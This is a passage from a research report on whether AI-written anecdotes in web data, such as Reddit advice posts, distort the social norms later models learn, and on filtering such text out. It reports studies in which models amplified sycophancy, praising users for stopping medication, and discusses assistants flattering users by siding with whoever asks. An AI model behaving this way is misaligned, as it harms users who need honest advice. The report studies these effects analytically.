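Finding enough human stories would be difficult. Hou and colleagues' 456,200 AITA posts, at a guess of 500 tokens each, come to about 0.23 billion tokens. That is less than 0.05% of a 500-billion-token training set, whereas Tice and colleagues used 1%. The replies would add a good deal, and other forums could supply more. A realistic share of stories might still be too small to visibly affect a small model. If so, the researchers would need to raise the share in steps and estimate where the effect begins.

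Money is less of an obstacle. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000, so five mixtures with three runs each would cost roughly $525,000. Adding the stories to an existing model near the end of its pretraining would be far cheaper. But in Minder and colleagues' work, early reflections changed the models' choices on new dilemmas and late ones didn't, so finding no effect in the cheaper experiment wouldn't rule out an effect from stories added earlier.

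## Whether the change grows from one model generation to the next

A distortion that one model picks up from invented stories could die out, stay about the same or grow as later models train on that model's stories. Researchers have often trained models on earlier models' output, but mostly to see whether the text stays fluent and varied. Nobody seems to have tracked verdicts on everyday quarrels from one generation to the next, so the evidence comes from studies of children's stories, tweets, personality traits and writing style.

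### How a rare norm disappears

Suppose that 1% of the stories people tell about house guests mention a rule that guests should strip the bed before they leave. A model learns from a sample of N such stories and writes N new ones, a second model learns only from those, and so on. The chance that the first sample misses the rule altogether is

chance of missing it = 0.99^N

That comes to 37% for 100 stories and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. Once the rule is missing from a set, it can't return, because the next model has no examples of it to learn from. If it survives, its frequency still shifts a little by chance, and the next round starts from the new frequency. The table assumes that each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its sample.

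| Stories per round | With the rule at the start | Lost after 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0.01% |

Chance alone eliminates most rare norms and makes a few more common, but it doesn't make the rule rarer on average. In the 16% of 100-story chains where the rule survives ten rounds, it has typically grown to about 6% of the stories.

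Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known as model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found that models lose rare content first and decline in quality later, and concluded that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects. But the loss can be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves, for simple word frequencies, that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to erase a norm that appears in 1% of several hundred thousand AITA posts, but it could erase one that appears in only five.

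Bias is a bigger threat to the more common norms, because chatbots tend to produce typical content. If each model mentioned the bed rule at 80% of the rate in its training text, the rule would fall from 1% of stories to about 0.1% after ten generations, no matter how many stories there were.

### Adding instead of replacing

In the table, each new set of stories replaces the last, but real web pages mostly accumulate. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much this difference matters. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The next model trained either on that collection alone or on that collection plus all the earlier ones.

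The models got steadily worse at predicting real TinyStories text when each round's generated text replaced the earlier training data, but they stayed as good or improved slightly when it was added to that data. By the tenth round of replacement, the smallest model was writing that "sharing is always easy to share her meal with her mom". The sentence is ungrammatical, though the moral about sharing is still more or less there.

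Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, a much simpler model. The error after one round, *c*, depends on the noise, the number of quantities to estimate and the sample size.

| Training data for the next model | Error after *n* rounds | *n* = 10 | *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | *c* × *n* | 10*c* | 100*c* |
| Only model output, but more of it each round | About *c* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) | 2.9*c* | 5.2*c* |
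| The original data and all output so far | *c* × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/*n*²) | 1.5*c* | 1.6*c* |

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When data accumulate, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the training set, so its random error moves the model by 1/*i* as much, and squaring that gives 1/*i*². The middle row rules out the explanation that accumulation helps only by supplying more text.

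The bound is good news about random error, but details may still be lost. In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved broad features such as gender, while details such as glasses seemed to disappear. This matters because everyday norms are mostly details. The bound also doesn't cover a model that errs in the same direction every time. In an invented example, narrators give in at the end of 30% of human stories, and every model writes that ending 5 percentage points more often than its training text does.

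- With replacement, the rate reaches 80% after ten rounds.
- With accumulation and no new human stories, it reaches 40% and keeps creeping up.
- If half of each new training set is fresh human writing, it settles at 35%.
- If only a tenth is fresh human writing, it settles at 75%.

In the last two cases, the final shift equals the models' push multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI-written share. Fresh human stories stop the shift from growing but don't reverse it.

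Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, studied a harsher version of the problem, in which an adversary mixes a model's own past output, including its mistakes, with the genuine examples. They proved that this makes no difference if the model can already guarantee success after a fixed number of examples, but that it can make models with weaker guarantees fail. A model facing this adversary can't treat an example as confirmation, because it may have written the example itself. Synthetic anecdotes create the same difficulty when they match what a model already expects people to do. However, the theory concerns which sentences are valid, and we can learn little from it about how common a norm is among people.

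### Seven traits passed down

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments on whether a tendency grows. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave each model one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about the chipmaker Nvidia's shares, and misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice.

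Roe and colleagues first used a small set of examples to give a model the trait. The model then answered prompts about personal dilemmas at work, in health and in daily life, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. That copy answered the prompts, and the cycle repeated. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers from 1 to 100 for the trait. They called it amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model with the trait.

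The traits mostly held steady or faded. Faith in luck grew when Roe and colleagues started with 24 examples and sampled 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 starting examples it fell to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. Bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle. When they repeated the settings that had produced amplification, changing only the random choices in later cycles, amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the first model, it recurred in only one of 170.

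A second set of trials used free-form documents, which resemble web text more than chat answers do. The trials covered three of the traits (bliss, misalignment and gloom about Nvidia) and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials. In the clearest cases, a trait grew when each cycle used 30 documents but not when it used 50. That looks like the chance drift described above, which arises in samples far smaller than a web crawl.

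Amplification also usually ruined the models. The less damaged ones answered in strings of emojis, and the worst apologised in loops. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural limit on amplification, because a model in that state is useless. Sycophancy was a partial exception. Some of the amplified models still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or running up credit card debt, so checking the grammar would not reveal the problem.

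### Why preference training was different

One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), did amplify traits reliably. DPO is a common form of post-training that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Training continued from the latest model instead of starting from a fresh copy. Bliss and faith in luck rose from cycle to cycle, in some runs to the top of the scale. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment only slightly. The answers stayed fairly coherent, though in some runs the sentences became very short.

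A model trained to imitate its predecessor has a fixed target, which it usually copies slightly imperfectly. Preference training instead moves the model toward the latest model and away from the original. If each round also starts from the previous round's weights, the changes accumulate. Suppose an assistant sides with the poster 60% of the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that by 1.5. After five rounds, it sides with the poster 92% of the time. If the developer returns to the original model before every round, the rate is 69% each time. In the experiments, returning to the original model mostly removed the amplification.

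Roe and colleagues also trained a single model repeatedly on its own documents without resetting it, and found no significant amplification. The trait grew only when the comparison kept favouring it and the model kept the changes from earlier rounds of training.

Commercial training could meet both conditions if a developer keeps updating an assistant on users' ratings and users keep preferring agreeable answers. But the experiment assumed that the newest model's answer always wins, while real users might tire of flattery. The models were also small by commercial standards, and the researchers scored each trait on only 12 questions.

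### Some kinds of writing drift more than others

Reddit may drift differently from the rest of the web. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), Kovač, Perez and colleagues built chains of 20 model generations from tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation, a fresh model of 1 to 2 billion parameters trained on a growing pool of human and AI text, then added posts to it. In the chains based on one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when AI wrote a sixteenth of the new text. They fell further when the AI share was an eighth and a quarter, and the decline levelled off at a share of about half. The AI share of new web training data is probably somewhere in that range.

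One of the two Reddit collections lost both quality and variety, while the other lost little of either. To find out why, Kovač and colleagues ran another 1,600 chains on 800 clusters of similar texts. Clusters tended to degrade more if their vocabulary was more varied, and less if their meanings were more varied or their writing was better. An advice forum covers a wide range of subjects, which should limit the degradation, but it also contains plenty of slang and typos, which may not help.

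When models trained on all three kinds of text at once, each kind still drifted largely on its own. Only three of the 21 statistically significant effects crossed from one kind to another, so clean encyclopedia articles probably won't protect what a model learns from advice threads.

Kovač and colleagues also tracked political lean, which is closer to a norm than vocabulary is. Ze Wang and others, whom Roe and colleagues cite, had earlier found that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, became more politically biased as it trained repeatedly on political articles it had written. Kovač and colleagues got a more mixed result with tweets by US senators. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing collections became more moderate. Moderately left-wing ones moved further left, and moderately right-wing ones crossed over to the left.

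All four movements make sense if the models were pulling everything towards a point slightly left of centre. Whether a bias grows or shrinks then depends on which side of that point the human writing starts. The share of neutral tweets generally rose, while the share of extreme ones fell. By analogy, a forum's unusually strict views on family duty might soften in later models, whereas a view that chatbots already favour, such as the importance of personal autonomy, could become more common.

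### When one company's model writes most of the text

A few companies supply most of the chatbots that people use, so one model's habits might dominate the shared pool of training text. Liu and Han (2026) tested this in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, using eight small open models from six organisations. In every generation, each model wrote texts for a common pool of 2,100, and then all eight trained on the pool, starting from their original weights. Over five generations, they varied the share written by Phi-2, a Microsoft model, from an equal 12.5% up to 90%.

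The eight models drifted in the same direction. When each wrote an equal share of the pool, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand. No share of Phi-2 text in the pool brought the other models closer to Phi-2's writing than equal shares did. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the main effect was to slow the drift, leaving the group about two and a half generations behind the group with equal shares. Phi-2 itself drifted slowly in that setting, and most of the pool was its text from an early stage of the shared drift. There was no clear slowdown when Qwen3 wrote half the pool instead.

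The direction came from a penalty for repeating words, which all the models had and which affects "the" and "of" most. When Liu and Han removed the penalties, these words became more common in every generation, and the models began to repeat themselves.

This experiment measured style rather than norms. Its models also went back to their original weights each time, which Liu and Han think may have stopped Phi-2's influence from building up. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) let each model continue from its previous weights, and their models did converge. Even so, Liu and Han's result is a reason to look at what the leading assistants have in common, as well as which of them writes the most. If every company trains its assistant to be agreeable, which assistant wrote a given anecdote may matter little.

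Human text slowed the drift but didn't change its path. The models drifted 20% less when humans wrote a quarter of the pool and 42% less when humans wrote half of it, compared with a pool in which Phi-2 wrote half.

### The loop through people

There are several reasons to take seriously the other loop, in which people absorb a chatbot's advice and then write in their own words.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems changed minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, even when the humans could earn £1,000 bonuses. People may also resist a chatbot less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all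 the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine.

People also seem to pick up chatbots' habits. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a preprint reporting that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT came out. They also cite an experiment in which writing with a one-sided AI assistant shifted people's attitudes, and another in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

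The best evidence against a strong loop comes from ordinary use over a longer period. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot built for the study. After four weeks of normal use, some participants got a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shift was about 1 percentage point, not statistically distinguishable from zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved a comparison group by 21 points.

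The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned. But low exposure isn't the full explanation, because people whose earlier chats offered more opportunities had over twice as many persuasive conversations and were no more persuaded. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more generally that the impressive results from studies haven't carried over to the real world.

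Personal advice differs from this experiment in that the woman with the kennel bill raises the subject herself, describes it at length and asks what to do, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to discuss it. Her conversation is more like the open one, where the effect was large. Such effects can last. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Participants' attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later.

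But an assistant giving advice isn't usually trying to change the user's mind, and it often agrees with what the user already thinks. Such agreement may not harden political opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI could make people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but that an AI told to strengthen those views had no such success. For personal conflicts, however, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that a flattering AI left people surer that they were in the right. Perhaps people want reassurance about how they handled a conflict more than about their political views.

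Whether the loop feeds on itself depends on how much of a change in advice comes back in what people write. Let *g* be the number of points by which people's writing shifts when models' advice shifts by one point. If later models learn the whole of that shift and pass it on, the total is

total shift = first shift × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = first shift / (1 − *g*)

The loop adds a quarter to the original change if *g* is 0.2 and doubles it if *g* is 0.5. The change grows without limit only if *g* is 1 or above. Nobody has measured *g* for everyday norms. If the switch from a neutral chatbot to a one-sided one is treated as a 100-point change in advice, Velez and colleagues' results suggest a *g* of about 0.01 for covert argument and 0.21 for a single open conversation. This comparison is rough, because people who ask for advice every week might shift further, but it gives no sign that the change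 would grow without limit.

### Which norms fade and which grow

Norms that many people write about will most likely persist. Old posts stay in the archives, and people keep writing new ones. In Roe and colleagues' larger samples, even artificial traits mostly stayed level. A model several generations from now should still learn that people resent a neighbour who changes an agreement without asking.

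Minority views and rare situations are more likely to fade, especially where chatbots write most of the new stories. In the kennel thread, the five votes against the poster would disappear first, along with the argument that she should have phoned. Each model generation would express the majority view slightly more confidently than the last, and no single step would look alarming.

The change can grow from one model generation to the next only if each generation has a bias in the same direction and something passes its effects on to the next. The most likely such bias is the habit of siding with whoever asks. People like agreeable advice, developers train assistants on people's preferences, and users who have been told they were right may return to the forum with a more one-sided account. Some evidence supports each of these steps, but nobody has tested the whole sequence. The effect would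 be much weaker if developers trained each new assistant from a fresh base model and checked specifically for flattery.

If models keep leaning the same way, the shift settles at a level proportional to the ratio of new AI-written stories to new human ones, so halving the number of human stories has the same effect as doubling the number of AI ones. Ibrahim and Zaki found no clear drop in posts to support forums in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but most people weren't yet in the habit of asking a chatbot first.

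## Whether filtering can keep AI-written stories out of training data

The shift in what models learn depends on the ratio of AI-written stories to human ones, so deleting AI-written stories helps only if developers keep most of the human ones. Provenance filtering means choosing training text by where and when it was written and who or what wrote it. Developers can do this in several ways, most of which work better on long articles than on short personal posts.

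### Keeping only old text

The simplest rule is to drop everything written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This needs no detector, and it works as well on a one-line reply as on a long story. It would still leave many AITA posts and replies, since Hou and colleagues' large collection of them ends in 2022.

An archived copy saved in 2021 can't contain ChatGPT's writing, but a live page dated 2021 can, because its owner may have changed it since. When Desai and colleagues gathered human texts for testing detectors, they had to exclude some pre-2022 web snippets because someone had later added AI-written summaries to them. A developer who wants clean old text should therefore use old crawls rather than rely on the dates on today's pages.

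Even old crawls contain some machine-made text, such as automatic translations and the output of earlier text generators. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in 2019 AI text appeared on 0.8% to 4.9% of pages, depending on how well connected the site was. Some of that may be detector error that their correction missed.

The larger problem is that the old record lacks the last four years of norms, and this gap grows every year. It leaves out people's views on new situations, such as getting a condolence note that a chatbot wrote. It also includes hardly any of the quarrels of people who were 14 in 2022 and are adults now.

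A developer could compromise by using old text for familiar situations and recent text only for new ones. What people owe a neighbour who minds their dog, for example, has probably changed little since 2022. But somebody would have to decide which norms had not changed, and attitudes to an old situation can shift quickly, as attitudes to working from home did during the pandemic.

### What a detector leaves behind

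A detector lets a developer keep recent text and delete only what looks AI-written. If *a* is the AI share before filtering, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate, then

AI share after filtering = *a*(1 − *s*) / [*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)]

Take an invented collection of a million personal posts, of which AI wrote 100,000.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Synthetic posts left | Human posts lost | AI share afterwards |
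|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 33% | 0.1% | 67,000 | 900 | 6.9% |
| Middling | 80% | 2% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2.2% |
| Best benchmark results | 97% | 0.01% | 3,000 | 90 | 0.3% |

The last row shows the figures Desai and colleagues report for the detector Pangram 4.1 and for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that they simply asked who had written each text. If those rates held on advice forums, filtering would remove nearly all the stories written entirely by AI.

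The detectors' test results probably don't hold for personal stories online. The test documents averaged 751 words and came from sources such as peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and encyclopedia articles. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written, although some of those may have been AI-written. Dolezal and colleagues call detection intractable in some contexts, such as very short text, so the short verdicts and reasons in a thread are harder to filter than the scenario.

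Filtering also deletes more human posts for each synthetic post it removes when AI text is rare. If AI had written only 2% of the million posts, the middling detector would delete 16,000 synthetic posts and 19,600 human ones.

Narrow kinds of story can stay distorted even after a fairly good filter. In the earlier pet-minding example, the middling detector would leave 480 of the 490 human stories and 200 of the 1,000 synthetic ones. The share of narrators who give in would fall from 50% to 39%, still well above the 30% in the human stories. That assumes the detector's mistakes are independent of one another. If one person produced all 1,000 stories with a single prompt that happened to specify a style the detector misses, nearly all of them would survive.

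Everyday stories are a small part of the web, and a developer who cared about them could afford to check them properly. Desai and colleagues found that checking 1,000 documents costs $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram at its standard rate. At Sol's price, checking all of Hou and colleagues' AITA posts would cost about $12,000. Checking the 3 billion pages that Common Crawl adds in a slow month would cost $81 million at the same price, so a developer would need something cheaper for the web as a whole.

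### Which true stories disappear

A filter wrongly deletes human posts from some groups more often than from others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* used about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general ones. A detector flagged 1.9% of posts by probably autistic users and 1.5% of posts by others. When the researchers kept only longer posts and cut each to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The detector was built in 2019 to recognise GPT-2, so the gap may be different in current products.

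The filter keeps 98.1% of autistic writers' posts and 98.5% of the other group's, so autistic writers' share of the remaining text falls by about 0.4% of its original size. A gap this small would hardly change what a model learns, though a false flag matters far more to a student whose teacher acts on it.

The loss could be larger for people writing in a second language. The same paper cites Liang and colleagues, who found that several popular detectors were more likely to flag text by non-native English speakers. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that the difference was significant only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Many advice posts and nearly all replies are shorter than that.

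If non-native speakers write 10% of a forum's human posts, and a detector wrongly flags 20% of theirs and 1% of everyone else's, their share of the remaining human posts falls to 8.2%. These rates are invented, but any drop in that share is a concern because the record is already overwhelmingly in English and tilted towards North America. The deleted posts might include many of those that take a different view of, say, what grown children owe their parents.

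A filter may delete more true stories by correctly detecting AI wording than by mistaking human wording for AI. In the million-post example, suppose 60,000 of the 900,000 human posts were true accounts that people had polished with a chatbot, and the middling detector flagged 80% of them. The filter would delete 48,000 of these true stories, nearly three times the number of untouched human posts it deleted by mistake. Some people who polish their posts this way struggle with English, and a filter could remove their writing whether or not they had used a chatbot.

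A newer kind of detection might let developers keep some of these stories. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas, meaning what the author decided to say. On a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified human ideas in AI prose 99% of the time. It was also right about 98% of texts that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, compared with 30 to 80% for the other leading closed models. With a model this accurate, a developer could keep true stories that a chatbot had tidied and remove those it had made up. It is unclear whether this would work on a 200-word complaint about a sister-in-law, since many of the test documents were much longer.

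### How deletion can tilt the rest

A detector that recognises a chatbot's usual style will catch bland stories more easily than stories that someone prompted the chatbot to make furious. Suppose that half of the 100,000 synthetic posts are bland and half are outrage stories, with the same endings as in the earlier example, and that the detector catches 95% of the bland stories and 65% of the outrage stories. Its average is then 80%, the same as the middling detector's.

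| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 900,000 | 882,000 |
| Bland AI stories | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Outrage AI stories | 50,000 | 17,500 |
| Narrator gives in | 30.3% | 29.6% |
| Narrator triumphs | 22.5% | 21.2% |

After filtering, the share of stories that end in triumph moves closer to the human rate of 20%. The share that end in giving in moves slightly further from the human rate of 30%, because the filter removed most of the bland stories, which had been offsetting the outrage stories. These errors are small, and the filtered collection is better overall. But a developer who looked only at the AI share, which fell from 10% to 2.2%, wouldn't notice that seven in eight of the remaining AI stories were now about outrage.

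### Filters for quality

Developers already run quality filters, but these mostly check form. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, which traced the page of machine-made nonsense in the public corpus FineWeb, also tested a service that deliberately feeds faulty code to AI crawlers. Two-thirds of the code samples had defects such as broken logic or invented facts. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public set of filters, compared with 95.0% of real code. A trivial format change raised the pass rate of machine-generated nonsense text from 16% to 92%.

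AI-written anecdotes are much harder for such filters to catch than nonsense, because they are grammatical and coherent and contain no facts a program could look up.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half at every step, differently each time, and the model slightly favours green words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count. Human text should be about half green. For a text of *n* words with *g* green ones, the score

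z = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

measures how far the count exceeds chance.

Suppose a model picks green words 65% of the time. A 200-word post then has about 130 green words and a score of 4.2, which fewer than one in 50,000 human posts of that length would reach by chance. A 40-word reply has about 26 green words and a score of 1.9, and about 4% of human replies that long would score at least as high. If the poster rewrites half of the 200-word post, the green count falls to about 115, which about 2% of human posts would reach. A developer who set the threshold low enough to catch short replies and rewritten posts would also delete many written by humans.

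Even an intact watermark is useful only to someone who can detect it, so a company that wanted to filter its training text would need every other company's key or detection service. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can turn watermarking off, and anyone can have a model that doesn't watermark its output reword a marked story. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to circumvent. Still, watermarks could catch many of the stories that people paste from a chatbot into Reddit unchanged, without knowing that they are marked.

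### Labelling laws

EU law now requires AI companies to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, according to *AI Act update*, a briefing from Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL. Companies that provide chatbots must also make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. These transparency duties, set out in Article 50 of the AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and a voluntary code sets out practical steps (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

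These duties only partly cover anecdotes that people paste from a chatbot. The company behind the chatbot must mark the text when the model produces it. A mark stored in metadata disappears when someone copies the words into a comment box, though one built into the choice of words may survive. The Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing, so a true story that a chatbot lightly corrected may carry no mark.

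The person who posts the story usually has no duty to label it. The Act's duties for users of AI systems don't apply to personal, non-professional use. Its labelling rule for text covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and a story about a quarrel over a kennel bill is unlikely to qualify. Article 50 also doesn't require Reddit to look for marks or require developers to remove marked text from their training data.

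California's AI Transparency Act doesn't cover AI-written personal stories, because it requires large AI providers to put disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. The state passed the law in 2024 and later postponed its effective date to August 2026.

The European marks also come late. FEDIL points out that the rules don't require labels on content published before they took effect. Crawls from before November 2022 are clean, and watermarks may help with text from late 2026 onwards. For the four years in between, developers have to rely on detectors.

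### Signed records of origin

Software could certify human text instead of marking AI text. A program computes a short fingerprint of a post and signs it with a secret key that belongs to the writer or the device. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the post and whether it has changed since. Dolezal and colleagues suggest moving towards records like these, modelled on C2PA, a standard for recording where a piece of media came from.

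A signature shows which key signed a text, but not who composed it. Somebody can retype a chatbot's story and sign it, and the signature will be valid. Software could also record keystrokes and pauses to show that the writer hesitated and went back as people do, but a program can imitate those patterns. And because changing even a comma invalidates the signature, a crawler that tidies the text would have to keep the original for the signature to be checked.

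For personal stories, the likely side effects are worse than the loopholes. Many people would be reluctant to sign a throwaway account's post about their marriage or a parent with a key that linked it to their other posts. A developer that accepted only signed posts would therefore get few of the stories people are ashamed of, and would lose every post from before the system existed.

### Checking that an account is human

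Reddit announced in March 2026 that it would label permitted automated accounts "[App]" and that accounts behaving suspiciously, for instance by posting too fast, may have to prove that a person is behind them (Biometric Update, *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*). Reddit expects such checks to be rare. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes the same policy as still in place in November.

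Reddit's preferred proof that a user is human is a passkey, a login that a person approves on a phone or computer. Reddit concedes that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something". The other options are outside services that check a face or an iris, and government identity documents, which Reddit likes least. Reddit later clarified its rules to require bots and AI agents to identify themselves and register, and to ban automated account creation.

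Reddit's human verification requirements don't forbid AI-written stories. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's report that writing posts or comments with AI doesn't break Reddit's policies, though moderators may set stricter rules for their own forums. In its announcement, Reddit acknowledged that such posts can "feel off" and left them to voters and moderators. It also described the conversation on Reddit as always real, "or at least, really creative writing".

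Checking that a person runs an account would do little to show that a person wrote its stories. In the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview, people ran 33 accounts that posted text written by AI models. The models' instructions, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, allowed them to make up a persona and past experiences but not to lie about facts or real events. Any of the people running the accounts could have approved a passkey when asked.

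The checks are more useful against bulk posting. Reddit's updated systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). Users wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day, so the systems stop about 0.2% of the total. Moderators removed over 81 million, or 3.7%, in the same period for various reasons. A developer that licenses Reddit's data would benefit from leaving out accounts with the "[App]" label and waiting a week or two before copying a thread, to give moderators time to remove suspected fakes.

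### Weighting trusted sources

Developers can also train more heavily on sources they trust, but choosing whole sites is imprecise. Visokay and colleagues' best-connected group of sites holds only 2.7% of pages, and keeping only those pages would roughly halve the AI share. Most personal sites are in the least connected group, where AI text is most common, so favouring institutions such as universities and news outlets would give less weight to people who write about their own families.

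*Anti-AI in the Wild* cites a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4, an older web corpus, became fully closed to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024.

Within a forum, a developer could trust only accounts that were active before ChatGPT, or posts with many votes. But Novaknown describes a trade in old accounts and reports a price of two cents per upvote, so about 40 cents would lift a planted post into the vote range of posts that chatbots quote. Trusting only old accounts would also exclude throwaway accounts, and with them many of the most private stories. Votes may even favour AI text, as La Cava and colleagues found for comments on r/relationship_advice.

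Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, took selection by source much further. They assembled about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, and documented its sources. Two small models trained on it performed about as well as others of their size, so careful sourcing needn't make a model perform badly. But few people openly license their accounts of family arguments, so a corpus like this would probably teach a model more about how people judged one another in old novels than about how people judge family disputes today.

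Commercial developers disclose much less. None of the leading ones appears to have published how it removes AI-written text from its pretraining data, how much it removes, or whether it treats personal stories differently from other pages. They have good reasons to do some filtering, and they may do a lot, but outsiders can't check how much they do or whether it also removes human-written stories by non-native speakers or the angriest narrators. Instead of filtering, developers can leave the web text as it is and add good examples, as in the pretraining experiments.

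### Origin and truth

These methods all test where a text came from, not whether the events happened. Bennett Madison's letter about the husband who kept his mask on during sex would pass nearly all of them. A person wrote it before ChatGPT existed, so it has no watermark, a date cutoff would keep it, and a good detector would rate it as human. Madison could have signed it and approved a passkey. An established magazine published it, so it also comes from a trusted source.

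The woman with the kennel bill might write English as a second language and ask a chatbot to fix her post. Even if everything in it is true and the twenty people who reply are real, the date cutoff would drop the thread, a detector might flag the story, and any watermark in the wording would be another reason to exclude it.

A developer who cared more about norms than about whether the stories really happened could keep both texts as hypothetical cases and rely on the replies for the norms. But most replies are too short for any detector to check for AI writing.
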